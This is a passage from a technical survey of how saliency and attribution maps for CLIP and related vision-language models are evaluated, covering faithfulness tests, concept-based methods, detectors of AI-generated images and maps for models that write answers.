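| gScoreCAM, RN50x16 | 56.61 | 20.83 | 16.34 |

On the same model, the Chefer method is slightly ahead on all three datasets. This doesn't make it better in general, because gScoreCAM was built for convolutional networks. The change of model accounts for all of the apparent advantage on COCO. All of these numbers measure localisation, so they provide little evidence about faithfulness. For ImageNet, the paper cites a success rate of 52.5% for a fixed blob at the centre of the image, which is higher than either method achieved on ViT-B/32.

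### What removing pixels measures

Deletion and insertion produce kinds of images that were rare in CLIP's training data. A classifier may mistake a revealed oval for a balloon. Similarly, CLIP may match a banana-shaped hole to "banana", and deletion would then give the map too low a score. Once most of the image is gone, nothing recognisable may be left.

Baniecki and colleagues consider such heavily masked inputs to be unlike the model's training data. FIxLIP therefore has a setting for how many squares and words to keep. A version fitted to lightly masked inputs was more accurate on the first half of the deletion curve, and one fitted to heavily masked inputs was more accurate on the second. Averaging over the whole curve hides this difference. The first half, where inputs are lightly masked, seems more relevant to questions about ordinary photographs.

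A map may also score well at insertion because a few pixels are enough to restore the output, even if they are not the ones that produced it originally. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes maps optimised directly for the insertion score on two convolutional networks, VGG16 and ResNet50. Their scores rose, but the highlighted pixels depended less on the internal pathways that the network uses for the unaltered image. Redundancy causes the opposite error, as the leave-one-out results for long film reviews suggest, because removing one of several sufficient cues changes the output little even if the model used that cue.

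The result of a faithfulness test also depends on which output is measured. Zhao and colleagues measured accuracy, but each of their maps explains the score for a single text. If removing yellow pixels lowered the scores for "banana" and "lemon" equally, accuracy would not change, and a map that correctly highlighted those pixels would look unfaithful.

Another common measure, faithfulness correlation, masks random groups of pixels and checks whether groups with more relevance cause larger changes in the output. Nishankar and colleagues computed it in their benchmark of 14 earlier methods on 10 architectures, none of them CLIP. In all 118 combinations of method and architecture for which they could compute it, the average score was between −0.072 and 0.085. Scores for individual images typically varied by 0.23 around their average, so Nishankar and colleagues call the measure indistinguishable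 from noise. They think modern vision transformers tolerate masking so well that the output hardly changes.

Their comparison with the spread between images is stricter than necessary. The full benchmark used 100 images, so an average would have a standard error of about 0.023, and 0.085 is more than three times that. Some of the averages may therefore differ from zero, but they are too small for ranking methods or judging a map of one photograph. Deletion on CLIP did separate the methods, with an average accuracy of 0.383 for raw attention and 0.246 for Grad-ECLIP, so the finding doesn't hold for every masking test.

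Nishankar and colleagues prefer to compare maps with the Shapley values of image segments, the averages used by SHAP. On Swin-T, a transformer with windowed attention, the maps' rank correlation with these values was 0.53 for their own method, HiLRP, and 0.52 for Grad-CAM, a difference well within the margin of error. Calculating Shapley values also involves masking, so this comparison has the same problem with unnatural images.

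### Maps that fall on the object

Localisation tests don't require altering the image, but they give an accurate map a low score when the model relied on context around the object. Zhao and colleagues say their localisation results don't measure faithfulness. Schneider's survey of art viewers didn't measure it either.

In *LeGrad*, the localisation and deletion tests showed very different gaps between the same two methods. On OpenImagesV7, a large set of photographs with marked points, LeGrad scored 48.38 for overlap with the named objects, while gradient-weighted attention scored 5.87. In the deletion test on the same model, the scores were much closer, at 15.06 and 18.66. The localisation test rescales each map and keeps only values above half the maximum. One background square with a very high value can therefore remove an object with moderately high values from the map entirely, even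 though the ranking of the other squares is still useful.

The pointing game has a more basic weakness, because it tests only the hottest point in a map. The AttnLRP maps whose relevance summed to zero could therefore still score 0.80 to 0.93. On another architecture, Swin-B, the relevance summed to 3.08 times the output and the map scored 0.98. When the total is wrong, the ranking may still be right, but the values can't be read as shares of the score. A good pointing result doesn't show whether the total is right.

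Nishankar and colleagues also tested a fixed blob at the centre of the image, which ignores the photograph and the model. It beat every real method on two localisation measures, average precision and overlap with the object, and did so well in the pointing game that the game was hardly useful for distinguishing good methods. The blob did well because most objects in ImageNet-S, the set of photographs with outlined objects that they used, are large and central.

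Zhao and colleagues also ran their pointing game on ImageNet-S, so the lack of a centre baseline makes Grad-ECLIP's score of 0.89 hard to interpret. The low scores of other methods are easier to interpret, because a map that hits a large central object in only 12% of photographs is clearly highlighting something else.

A saliency method's score on one model is also a poor guide to its score on another. Nishankar and colleagues found that Grad-CAM hit the object in 93% of images on an ordinary ViT-B classifier. Zhao and colleagues found that it did so in 18% on CLIP ViT-B/16, using photographs from the same collection. The implementations may differ, but a method's success on a classifier doesn't guarantee success on CLIP.

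### Scrambling the weights

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed another kind of test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) explains that some maps look convincing even though they are unrelated to the model's decision. An edge detector, for example, outlines the object in any photograph. The test replaces the learned weights with random numbers, from the deepest layers back to the earliest, and compares the map at each stage with the original. Randomizing the weights erases what the model learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

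A companion test checks whether the map changes when the model is trained on shuffled labels instead of correct ones. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) names guided backpropagation and deconvolution, two older gradient methods, as the best-known failures when the weights are random. It also stresses that passing both tests isn't sufficient. Noise generated from the weights would explain nothing but would still pass, because it would change completely whenever the weights changed.

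Recent results for attention-based maps depend on how researchers measure the change. *Dynamic Accumulated Attention Map for Interpreting Evolution of Decision-Making in Vision Transformer* (2025) reports that random weights destroyed its maps for DeiT-small, a small vision transformer. *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a transformer for medical images, tested a version of rollout that uses gradients. Randomisation changed how the squares ranked and which were hottest, but the cosine similarity between the maps before and after stayed close to 1, which on its own would look like a clear failure.

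Cosine similarity is misleading here because the maps are smooth and never negative. Two unrelated maps whose values vary at random between 0.8 and 1.2 have a cosine of about 0.99. After randomisation, the model's built-in map still had a cosine of 0.963 with the original, although their rank correlation was negative and the overlap between their hottest tenths was 0.109, about what chance would give. The high cosines that Zhao and colleagues reported between phrase maps and sums of word maps may be misleading for the same reason.

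The available figures for LRP are mostly for convolutional networks. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised all the layers of VGG-16 and found that maps made with the ε-rule had a rank similarity of 0.341 to the originals, the highest of the methods it compared. On ResNet-50, the γ-rule and the ε-rule had similarities of 0.254 and 0.250, close to the highest values there. Randomisation therefore changed most of the ranking, but LRP preserved more of it than many other methods. For transformers, Nishankar and colleagues report that HiLRP's maps depend on the learned weights.

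Some of the similarity that remains after randomisation may be harmless. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) criticises the test, and *Playing the network backward* gives the main reason, that the structure of the image and the scale of the activations survive randomisation. A bright object on a dark background can produce large activations even in a random network, so accurate maps of the trained and randomised networks might both highlight it. Several of the critics, including Binder, Montavon and Samek, also helped to introduce LRP and so have an interest in the matter, but anyone can check their argument on a random network.

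None of these results is for CLIP, which has two encoders that could be randomised. Randomising only the text encoder would be a useful test of whether a map depends on what the model has learned about the words. A raw attention map from the image encoder would not change.

### What to ask before using a map as evidence

A reader needs to know which model and which output the map explains. For CLIP, this includes the text, the starting layer and any change to the model, such as the use of a single attention head or CLIP Surgery's second path. Faithfulness scores should come from the same version of CLIP and from images like those the argument is about. The scores are much more informative when compared with those of a random map and, for localisation, a centre blob. Tests that randomise the weights should compare maps by the ranking of their squares or by their hottest squares, as well as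 by cosine similarity.

A method that scores well on average can still be wrong about one photograph, so the most useful evidence is a test on that photograph. Suppose CLIP gives a photograph a similarity of 0.30 with "a person holding a cup", and the map highlights the hands. One can cover the hands, then instead cover an equally large region the map does not highlight, and compare the scores. If they are 0.22 and 0.29, the hands mattered more, as the map indicated. If both are 0.28, the map overstates the difference between the two regions.

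Repeating the test with a grey patch, a blur and a piece of background helps show whether the patch itself caused the drop. To support a claim about CLIP's choice between two captions, researchers should measure the difference between the captions' scores. If the claim is about CLIP in general, they should choose the photographs before they see the maps.

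## Whether the highlighted place tells which feature was used

Even a faithful map for "banana" doesn't show whether the fruit, its colour or its texture raised the score. To find out, researchers have to change one of these and keep the others the same, or identify what kind of content each part of the model contributes. Such experiments separate the effects of objects and backgrounds fairly well, but they have made less progress with those of a single object's properties.

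### Masking whole regions

Agarwal and colleagues made the water ouzel map, which highlighted the water around the bird, with a method called Cluster-based Concept Importance (CCI). CCI computes its values by intervening on the model. It first uses K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to sort CLIP's patch tokens by vector similarity into a few groups, for example seven. In a photograph of a bird on a river, one group might cover the bird, another the water and a third the bank.

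CCI then hides one group at a time. In every layer and head, it sets the raw attention matches to that group's squares to minus infinity, so the softmax gives them a weight of zero and no token can draw on them. It recomputes the similarity score and records the drop. If $s$ is the original score and $s_k$ the score without group $k$, the group's weight on the map is

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}$$

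Suppose the score is 0.30 and becomes 0.22 without the bird, 0.27 without the water and 0.31 without the bank. The drops are 0.08, 0.03 and −0.01, so the weights are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.1. The bank gets a negative weight because it lowered the match, which gradient-weighted attention would not have shown.

Hiding squares inside the attention layers avoids the grey patches and banana-shaped holes that come with deleting pixels. CCI also does very well in the usual faithfulness tests. On ImageNet, its deletion score was 0.181, compared with 0.246 for Grad-ECLIP, and its insertion score was 0.418, compared with 0.384. When the task was to find the right COCO photograph among the top five, the deletion score fell from 0.267 to 0.106. Some of this lead is expected, because CCI ranks regions by the effect of removing them, and the deletion test also removes regions.

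The clusters are concepts only in a loose sense. The vectors of a banana's squares may be similar because the squares all show a banana, because they are yellow or because the skin is smooth. CCI is therefore good evidence about which region mattered, but not about which property of that region mattered.

### Changing the background and keeping the object

Agarwal and colleagues used CCI to check a common measure of reliance on context. CounterAnimals, a 2024 benchmark, divides animal photographs into an easy set and a hard set with less typical backgrounds. People take CLIP's lower accuracy on the hard set as a sign that it relies on the background. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy set and 46.6% of the hard set.

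For each error, they made a CCI map for the label CLIP chose and outlined the foreground with a segmentation tool. They classed the error as background-driven if the heat overlapped more with the background than with the foreground. Only 6.2% of the errors in the easy set and 7.3% in the hard set were background-driven. Across both sets, about 60% were confusions between classes that GPT-4o judged to look alike, such as a jaguar and a cheetah. The extra errors in the hard set therefore seem to come mostly from poses, viewpoints and look-alike animals.

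This argument relies on the maps to classify the errors. Agarwal and colleagues also built a dataset, COVAR, to test the effect of the background directly. They took 50 photographs from each of 33 ImageNet classes and used an image editor to place each object in 20 settings, including a beach, a living room and a railway track, which produced 33,000 pictures. They then made 11 more versions of each picture by changing the object's size, the viewpoint, the orientation or the framing, for a total of 396,000.

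Changing the background lowered the accuracy of CLIP ViT-B/16 by 23.8 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for slugs, alligator lizards and water ouzels. The drop for water ouzels supports the saliency map, which suggested that CLIP recognised the bird by the water.

Some of the fall may not be due to the background, because an image editor may also alter the object despite an instruction to leave it intact. But the errors often matched the new setting. CLIP called a spider on a beach a crab, and pictures with railway tracks often got labels such as "locomotive" or "bullet train" whatever object they showed.

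The table shows results for OpenAI's ViT-B/16. The last two columns are shares of the errors.

| Change to the picture | Accuracy | Errors with heat on the background | Confusions between similar classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| New background only | 52.2% | 15.6% | 43.7% |
| Also mirrored left to right | 52.3% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| Also turned upside down | 35.2% | 14.2% | 37.9% |
| Also seen from another viewpoint | 26.1% | 16.8% | 31.3% |
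| Also with a smaller object | 25.0% | 33.9% | 23.7% |

Changing the viewpoint and shrinking the object each reduced accuracy by almost the same amount, but only shrinking the object greatly increased the share of errors in which the saliency map highlighted the background. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that CLIP relies on the background when the object is small. In one example, CLIP recognised a large elephant on a railway track but labelled a smaller version of the same elephant a freight car.

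That is plausible, but the measure may exaggerate the effect. Some objects shrank by a factor of eight, so an object that had filled the picture would cover only about two squares by two. At that size, a cluster that spreads even slightly beyond the object covers more background than object. The same problem affects the comparison of patch sizes. Among models trained on the DataComp dataset, the share for small objects was 30.5% with 16-pixel squares and 50.7% with 32-pixel squares. Larger squares may make a model rely more on context or may only make its maps coarser.

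Among 18 versions of CLIP and related models, the larger ones were more accurate but still had the problem. The best, a ViT-H model trained on five billion filtered image-text pairs, averaged 56.8% accuracy across the eight kinds of picture. With small objects, the saliency maps for 30.4% of its errors still showed heat on the background.

COVAR separates the object from its setting but keeps the object's kind, colour and texture together. For example, CLIP still did well on zebras against new backgrounds, but it could have recognised the animal or just its stripes. The oddly coloured fruit described earlier are a better test of colour because the colour changes while the kind of fruit stays the same.

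### Training the map to stay on the object

If a map shows reliance on the background, one could train the model until the relevance moves to the object. Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf tried this in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (2022), using vision transformers trained as ordinary image classifiers, not CLIP. They fine-tuned the models on a fairly small number of images with foreground masks, using a loss that penalised relevance on the background, rewarded relevance on the foreground and encouraged confident predictions. The classifiers became markedly more accurate on test sets that differ from the training data, for example in their backgrounds or object poses.

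The gain in accuracy is more informative than the improved maps, because a model trained to produce a certain map may learn to produce it without changing what it relies on. Better accuracy on unfamiliar pictures suggests that the training did change how the models classify. But the loss only constrains where relevance falls, so a classifier that switched from using the grass to using the cow's colour would satisfy it as well as one that learned the cow's shape.

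### Linking words to regions

An ordinary map can't show which word of a caption matched which region, as the tests on grids of four photographs made clear. Suppose two models score a photograph of a dog and a cat with the caption "a dog and a cat", and that each word-region pair contributes as follows:

| Contribution to the score | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| "dog" with the dog's region | 0.20 | 0.075 |
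| "dog" with the cat's region | −0.05 | 0.075 |
| "cat" with the dog's region | −0.05 | 0.075 |
| "cat" with the cat's region | 0.20 | 0.075 |
| Total for each region | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Total for each word | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Both models return a score of 0.30 and produce the same image map and the same word map. But model A matches each word to the right animal, while model B weights both regions equally for each word, as might happen if it had learned only that pets appear together.

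Moeller, Tilli and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP models with Second-Order Attributions*, derive a method that estimates the values for the pairs. They compare the image $a$ and the caption $b$ with two references that should carry no information, a black image $r_a$ and a text of padding tokens $r_b$, and start from

$$f(a,b) - f(r_a,b) - f(a,r_b) + f(r_a,r_b)$$

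where $f$ is the similarity score. The subtractions remove everything that depends on only one of the inputs. For example, take $f = xy + 5x$ with $x = 2$, $y = 3$ and both references at zero. The full output is 16, and the expression gives 16 − 0 − 10 + 0 = 6, which is exactly the part $xy$ that needs both.

They rewrite this difference as an integral over second derivatives, which measure how the effect of one input changes with the other. CLIP's encoders run separately, so the integral splits into one factor for each encoder:

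$$A_{ij} = (a - r_a)_i\Big(\sum_k J^a_{ki}\,J^b_{kj}\Big)(b - r_b)_j$$

Here $J^a_{ki}$ is the effect of image feature $i$ on coordinate $k$ of the image vector, averaged over 50 points on the straight line from the reference to the real input. $J^b_{kj}$ is the same average for text feature $j$ and the text vector. A pair of features gets a high value if the image feature and the text feature change their vectors in the same direction. Summing these values over the features of each token gives one number for each pair of image square and word.

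These numbers sum to the four-term difference, apart from a small numerical error. They sum to CLIP's score only if the references have near-zero similarity with everything, which is doubtful. In an earlier example, CLIP gave a photograph of a bald man a similarity of about 0.16 with "a rocket in space", so even unrelated pairs can score well above zero. Moeller and colleagues also start from the second-to-last hidden layer, where the patch tokens have already taken in content from other squares, so their method has the same limitation as one-layer relevance maps.

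They ran the pointing game on each noun's map before and after training the models further on captioned photographs from the same collection. That training used CLIP's usual loss and no bounding boxes.

| Model and photographs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI ViT-B/16, COCO | 79.0% | 82.9% |
| OpenAI ViT-B/16, Flickr30k | 72.1% | 79.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (LAION), COCO | 63.3% | 83.2% |
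| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 (LAION), Flickr30k | 52.0% | 61.8% |

So CLIP can link nouns to regions without training on regions, and more captions of the right kind strengthen the links. Before this extra training, the links in the LAION model varied greatly between objects. On average, 92% of the positive relevance for "sheep" fell inside the sheep's box, compared with 7% for "snowboard".

In COCO photographs with two different objects, the value between a noun and its own object was positive in 97.1% of cases, while the value between a noun and the other object was negative in 65.6%. The models therefore often behave like model A in the example. The exceptions tended to come from scenes such as bathrooms and tennis courts, where the same objects usually appear together. Such scenes accounted for about half of the failures in which less than a fifth of the relevance fell inside the box.

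Moeller and colleagues also replaced one noun in each of 100 COCO captions with another plausible object, and CLIP's score fell in 95.2% of cases. The value linking the noun to the object's region fell equally often. This is strong evidence that the nouns matter and that the method detects the change. It doesn't show which of the object's features CLIP matches to the noun, because the replacement will usually differ from the original in colour and shape as well as in kind. Replacing "banana" with "lemon" would be more informative, since the colour would stay the same.

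The weighted Banzhaf method of Baniecki and colleagues, FIxLIP, also assigns values to pairs, but it measures them by masking. For two inputs $i$ and $j$, the value is the average of

$$f(S \cup \{i,j\}) - f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S \cup \{j\}) + f(S)$$

over random sets $S$ of the other squares and words. This is the same kind of four-term difference, computed from CLIP's actual scores on masked inputs. It also works for two squares of the image, so it could distinguish the two toy models from earlier that scored a person with a frisbee, one by adding the cues and the other by requiring both. The method of Moeller and colleagues can't do that, because it only pairs squares with words.

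Both methods show which word a region supports, but a strong link between "banana" and a patch of yellow fruit could still depend on the colour alone.

### Naming what the attention heads contribute

In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-based Decomposition* (2023), the work that appliedAI's page summarises, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt took a different approach. Each layer of the image encoder adds its output to the class token, so the final image vector is a sum. Leaving aside the feed-forward layers, which directly add little, and the class token's starting value, it is approximately

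$$F_I \approx \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h}$$

where $c_{i,l,h}$ is what the class token takes from token $i$ through head $h$ of layer $l$. Every term is a vector in the space that CLIP shares between images and texts, so one can compare it with any text. Summing over heads gives a contribution for each place in the image. Summing over places gives a contribution for each head, and that can reveal what kind of content the head adds.

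To label the heads, they collected 3,498 descriptions written by ChatGPT and ran an algorithm called TextSpan, which picks the description whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output across many images. It then removes that direction from the outputs and from the remaining descriptions, and repeats. Keeping only the directions of 60 descriptions for each of the 64 heads in the last four layers of ViT-L/14 gave 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 75.3% for the full model. Random directions gave lower accuracy at every set size they tried.

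Many heads specialised. The top descriptions for one head were "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" and "An oval". Other heads had descriptions mostly about colours, textures, animals, letters, numbers of objects or places. This comes closer to answering the banana question, because a colour head and a shape head can use the same squares and still make separate contributions.

To check whether the labels mean anything, Gandelsman and colleagues used Waterbirds, a dataset of water birds and land birds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. Models tend to misclassify a water bird shown on land. The researchers replaced the contribution of each head labelled as encoding locations with its average, then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the model classified least accurately.

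| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads helped more than removing ten random heads in all three models, so the labels pick out something the models use. But random removal accounts for 10 of the 25 points gained on ViT-L/14 and more than half of the gain on ViT-B/16, so the raw improvement overstates how much of the effect is specific to the location heads.

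The same experiment would work for the yellow banana. One could remove the colour heads and measure how far the score for "banana" falls, then repeat this with the shape heads and with random heads. A large drop only when the colour heads are removed would be good evidence that the model relies on colour.

A small contribution from the colour heads would be harder to interpret, because the decomposition covers only what each head adds directly to the image vector. A head labelled "animals" or "objects" draws on tokens that earlier layers have already processed, and those layers may have used yellow to form a concept such as "banana". CLIP could then depend on colour even though the colour heads added little directly. Gandelsman and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out indirect effects and that not every head has a clear role. They also asked ChatGPT for more descriptions of the patterns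 they had noticed, such as colours, which may make some heads appear to fit their labels better than they do.

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) study one of the indirect routes in their next paper, *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*. They trace the output of each neuron in the feed-forward layers through the later attention heads to the image vector. Replacing these effects with averages for a single late layer of ViT-B/32 lowered ImageNet accuracy from about 63% to 29.6%. The feed-forward layers were therefore more important than their small direct contribution suggested.

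The neurons are also harder to label than the heads. Each one matters for fewer than 2% of images, but it often responds to several unrelated things, such as ships and cars. One neuron's descriptions included a stretch limousine, a pinstriped suit and the neck folds of a bullmastiff. The researchers used these overlaps to generate pictures that fool CLIP by including objects that share neurons with the wrong class. This makes it hard to divide cues neatly into colour, shape and kind, since one neuron may carry parts of several.

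A more recent method divides CLIP's score among named concepts. Ozdemir, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, start with thousands of phrases such as "has feathers" and "made of metal", and learn one direction $a_j$ for each. Their system, EZPC, then classifies images with the score

$$\sum_j (F_I \cdot a_j)(F_T \cdot a_j)$$

so a concept contributes strongly if both the image and the label match it. One part of the training keeps each direction close to CLIP's text vector for its phrase. The other keeps the predictions close to CLIP's.

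Giving more weight to CLIP's predictions raised accuracy but also brought in concepts unrelated to the image. With the paper's chosen setting, its combined accuracy measure fell from 0.693 to 0.682 on a 100-class version of ImageNet and from 0.530 to 0.481 on the full set. The paper calls the explanations faithful by construction, which is true of EZPC's own score. But CLIP computes its score differently, and the two models' accuracy differs noticeably on the full ImageNet.

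A high value for "yellow" in such an explanation would also be ambiguous. CLIP's text vectors for "yellow" and "banana" are probably similar, so an image vector that matches one will tend to match the other. A green banana might still raise the value for "yellow" if CLIP recognised it as a banana. The list of concepts gives a researcher a specific hypothesis, but the researcher still has to recolour the fruit to test it.

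### Do CLIP-based detectors of AI-made images rely on meaning?

Detectors of AI-generated images illustrate these problems well because the cue may have no particular place in the picture. Older detectors look for faint regular patterns that image generators leave in the pixels. Cozzolino, Poggi and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP*, built a detector from CLIP's features instead. They trained a linear classifier on vectors from the next-to-last layer of ViT-L/14, using up to 10,000 real photographs and as many images generated from the same captions.

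Cozzolino and colleagues' detector kept working after they cropped, shrunk and compressed the images, which destroys many of the faint patterns. They measured its performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the chance that a detector gives a random generated image a higher score than a random real one. Guessing gives 50%. Across 18 generators, the AUC of their best version fell only from 90.0% to 85.2%, while the AUC of an older detector by Corvi and colleagues fell from 84.2% to 70.8%. Cozzolino and colleagues took this as a sign that their detector relies on "higher-level semantic features".

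The result is evidence against the detector depending entirely on patterns too fine to survive shrinking. But many surface features survive, including colour balance, contrast and the smoothness of large areas. One test used images from Stable Diffusion XL reduced from 1,024 pixels wide to 256. The detector itself shrinks every image to fit CLIP, to 224 pixels a side in the usual ViT-L/14. It would have discarded most of the detail lost in that reduction anyway, so its success on those images is weak evidence that it uses meaning.

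In a more direct test, they passed real photographs through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion XL, the part of the generator that compresses and then reconstructs images. This leaves the picture looking the same but adds traces like those in generated images. When the detectors had to separate these photographs from Stable Diffusion XL images, the AUC of the CLIP-based detector fell from 90.1% to 84.0%, and Corvi's fell from 100% to 67.6%. This test is much better evidence than the resizing because it changes the traces but keeps the content. It shows that the CLIP-based detector depends less on those traces than Corvi's does.

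In *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) got a very different result with another CLIP-based detector, C2P-CLIP. They studied inpainting, in which a generator replaces part of a photograph. Common inpainting tools pass the whole picture through an autoencoder, so they also leave traces outside the edited region. The researchers compared ordinary inpainted images with versions that kept the same generated content but had the original pixels restored everywhere else.

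The table shows how often three detectors called each kind of picture fake. For the two CLIP-based detectors, the figures for untouched photographs are calculated from their published accuracy and recall.

| Picture | C2P-CLIP | Cozzolino's CLIP detector | Corvi's detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched photograph | about 26% | about 4% | 1% |
| Photograph passed through an autoencoder | 68% | not reported | 91% |
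| Inpainted image | 66% | 36% | 89% |
| Inpainted image with original background restored | 38% | 17% | 11% |

C2P-CLIP flagged 68% of the real photographs that had only been through the autoencoder, about the same share as for the inpainted images. Those photographs contained no generated content, so the detector must respond strongly to the changes the autoencoder makes. Generated content seems to have some effect too, since the detector flagged more inpainted images with restored backgrounds than untouched photographs.

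The 68% does not show that Cozzolino and colleagues were wrong about their own detector, because C2P-CLIP is a different model and the two tests measure different things. AUC measures how often a detector ranks generated images above the altered photographs, and it can stay high even when a fixed threshold produces many more false alarms. The photographs may also have differed in size, which affects how much of the trace survives when a detector shrinks them.

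The third column is more relevant to the 2023 claim. Restoring the original background cut the share of inpainted images that Cozzolino's detector flagged from 36% to 17%, and its AUC from 84.4% to 67.3%, although the generated content had not changed. So at least on inpainted images, this detector also uses traces outside the edited region. The evidence supports the narrower claim that the detector depends less on low-level traces than Corvi's does and can work when some of them are gone. It is still unknown whether the rest of its success comes from meaning.

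Even the autoencoder test doesn't fully separate pixel statistics from meaning. Nebioglu and colleagues found that inpainting slightly distorts faces outside the edited region, enough to cause a small change in identity as measured by a face-recognition model. A detector that responded to an odd-looking eye would be using more than pixel statistics.

Saliency maps would have been little help in identifying which evidence the model used. Nebioglu and colleagues trained CLIP ViT-B/32 on ordinary inpainted images. Its accuracy was 98.4% on such images but only 59.8% when their backgrounds were restored. A second copy, trained on images with restored backgrounds, reached 75.3% on the same restored-background test. The two copies clearly used different evidence, yet their attention-rollout maps overlapped with the edited region almost equally, at 0.376 and 0.380. Rollout is a weak method, and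 a map that depends on the output might have shown a larger difference. Even then, heat spread across the picture could reflect a change in overall colour or lighting just as well as traces left by an autoencoder.

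## Whether maps can follow the reasoning of models that write answers

CLIP returns one score for each pair of image and text. Newer vision-language models such as LLaVA and Qwen-VL write answers, and some write a long chain of reasoning first. An image encoder turns the image into tokens, which join the tokens of the question in one sequence. A language model then predicts the answer one token at a time, adding each token to the sequence before predicting the next. Each token it writes therefore has its own score and its own map. If the maps are accurate, they might show whether a model that mentions a boat's oars used them to reach its answer.

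*LVLM-Interpret* (Ben Melech Stan, Aflalo and colleagues, 2024) is an interactive tool that adapts gradient-weighted attention to models that write answers. Because images and words share one sequence in these models, each generated word has one row in the relevance matrix $R$, with an entry for every image token and every earlier word. The tool can therefore compare how much relevance the image and the question each receive.

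In one example, LLaVA said that a garbage truck's door was open or closed depending on how the question was phrased, and the relevance for "open" and "closed" fell more on the text than on the image. In another, the researchers recoloured a man's shirt and LLaVA's answer changed to match, with the relevance falling more on the image. The maps agree with the behaviour in both cases, but the evidence for what the answers depended on came from rephrasing the question and recolouring the shirt. The maps also start at the input of the language model, after the image tokens have mixed inside the image encoder, so they miss that mixing, as one-layer CLIP maps do.

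### From one row per word to one map per answer

A separate map for each word of a long answer is hard to take in. Shen (2025), in *GLIMPSE*, combines them in three steps. The first computes gradient-weighted attention in every layer $\ell$, but replaces the plain average over heads with a weighted one:

$$E_\ell = \sum_h w_\ell^h\,(\nabla A_\ell^h \odot A_\ell^h)^+$$

A head gets a large weight $w_\ell^h$ if its attention is concentrated where the gradient is positive. The method then scales each row of $E_\ell$ to sum to 1.

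The second step accumulates relevance across layers:

$$R \leftarrow R + (I + \alpha_\ell E_\ell)R, \qquad \alpha_\ell \propto g_\ell\, e^{\lambda \ell}$$

Here $g_\ell$ is the size of the layer's gradients, and $e^{\lambda\ell}$ gives later layers more weight. As printed, the update counts the old relevance twice, once in $R$ and once through $I$, which halves the weight of what each layer adds.

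The third step adds up the rows of the generated words:

$$\tilde{R} = \sum_t \beta_t R_t, \qquad \beta_t = \frac{p_t\,a_t}{\sum_k p_k\,a_k}$$

where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to word $t$, and $a_t$ is that word's average relevance to the question. Suppose a model writes "rice" with $p = 0.9$ and $a = 0.04$, and "noodles" with $p = 0.3$ and $a = 0.03$. The products are 0.036 and 0.009, so "rice" supplies 80% of the combined map and "noodles" 20%.

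Shen gives a similar example in which the model described dishes of food and invented the noodles. The map for "noodles" highlighted a region without any, but it contributed little to the combined map because the model had low confidence in the word. This makes the combined map tidier but hides the mistake, so someone looking for invented details needs the map for the single word.

Shen tested the method on a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL. One test compared the maps with records of where people looked when they answered the same questions. Another used deletion and insertion on the top-ranked 30% of the image, scored by the probability the model still assigned to its original answer.

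| Map | Rank correlation with human attention | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.015 | 0.723 | 0.249 |
| Chefer method, all layers | −0.153 | 0.896 | 0.194 |
| Chefer method, last 12 layers | 0.171 | 0.719 | 0.321 |
| GLIMPSE | 0.250 | 0.617 | 0.424 |
| Human attention | not applicable | 0.589 | 0.502 |

The Chefer method did much worse with all layers than with only the last 12. GLIMPSE uses every layer, but its weighting includes a factor, $e^{\lambda\ell}$, that grows with layer depth. At Shen's setting of $\lambda = 0.2$, this factor alone puts about 91% of the weight on the last 12 layers. Without it, GLIMPSE's correlation with human attention fell from 0.250 to −0.167. Most of GLIMPSE's improvement over the Chefer method therefore depends on largely ignoring the early layers, and its maps show little about how content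 moved through those layers.

The human maps in the last row predicted what the model's answers depended on better than any map computed from its attention and gradients, even though they contain no information about the model. This is probably because people and the model need the same parts of the picture to answer the question. A map can therefore get a good deletion score by marking where the answer is, without tracing how the model reached it.

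### Heat that arrives through earlier words

When a model writes an answer, relevance can reach the image through words the model has already written, which has no equivalent in CLIP's image map. Suppose a model writes "a plate and a fork", and the word "fork" has a weight of 0.2 on the fork's part of the image and 0.4 on the earlier word "plate". If "plate" had a weight of 0.5 on the plate's part of the image, the propagation rule adds 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to the "fork" map at the plate, so the map highlights the plate as strongly as the fork.

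If the map for the word "fork" shows heat on a nearby plate, there are two possible explanations. The model may have used the plate to work out what the object beside it was. Or the word "plate", already in the answer, may have made "fork" a likely next word, as it would in a text without a picture. In that case, the plate's pixels influenced "fork" only through the word "plate". After several hundred words of reasoning, most of a map's heat could come from this kind of indirect influence through earlier words.

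Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Token Activation Map to Visually Explain Multimodal LLMs*, found the same pattern with plates and forks in a different kind of map, which compares each image token's final vector with the output weights for a word. Their remedy, TAM, subtracts the maps of related words:

$$\bar{A}_i = \Big(A_i - s\sum_k \frac{r_{ik}}{\sum_m r_{im}}\,A_k\Big)^+$$

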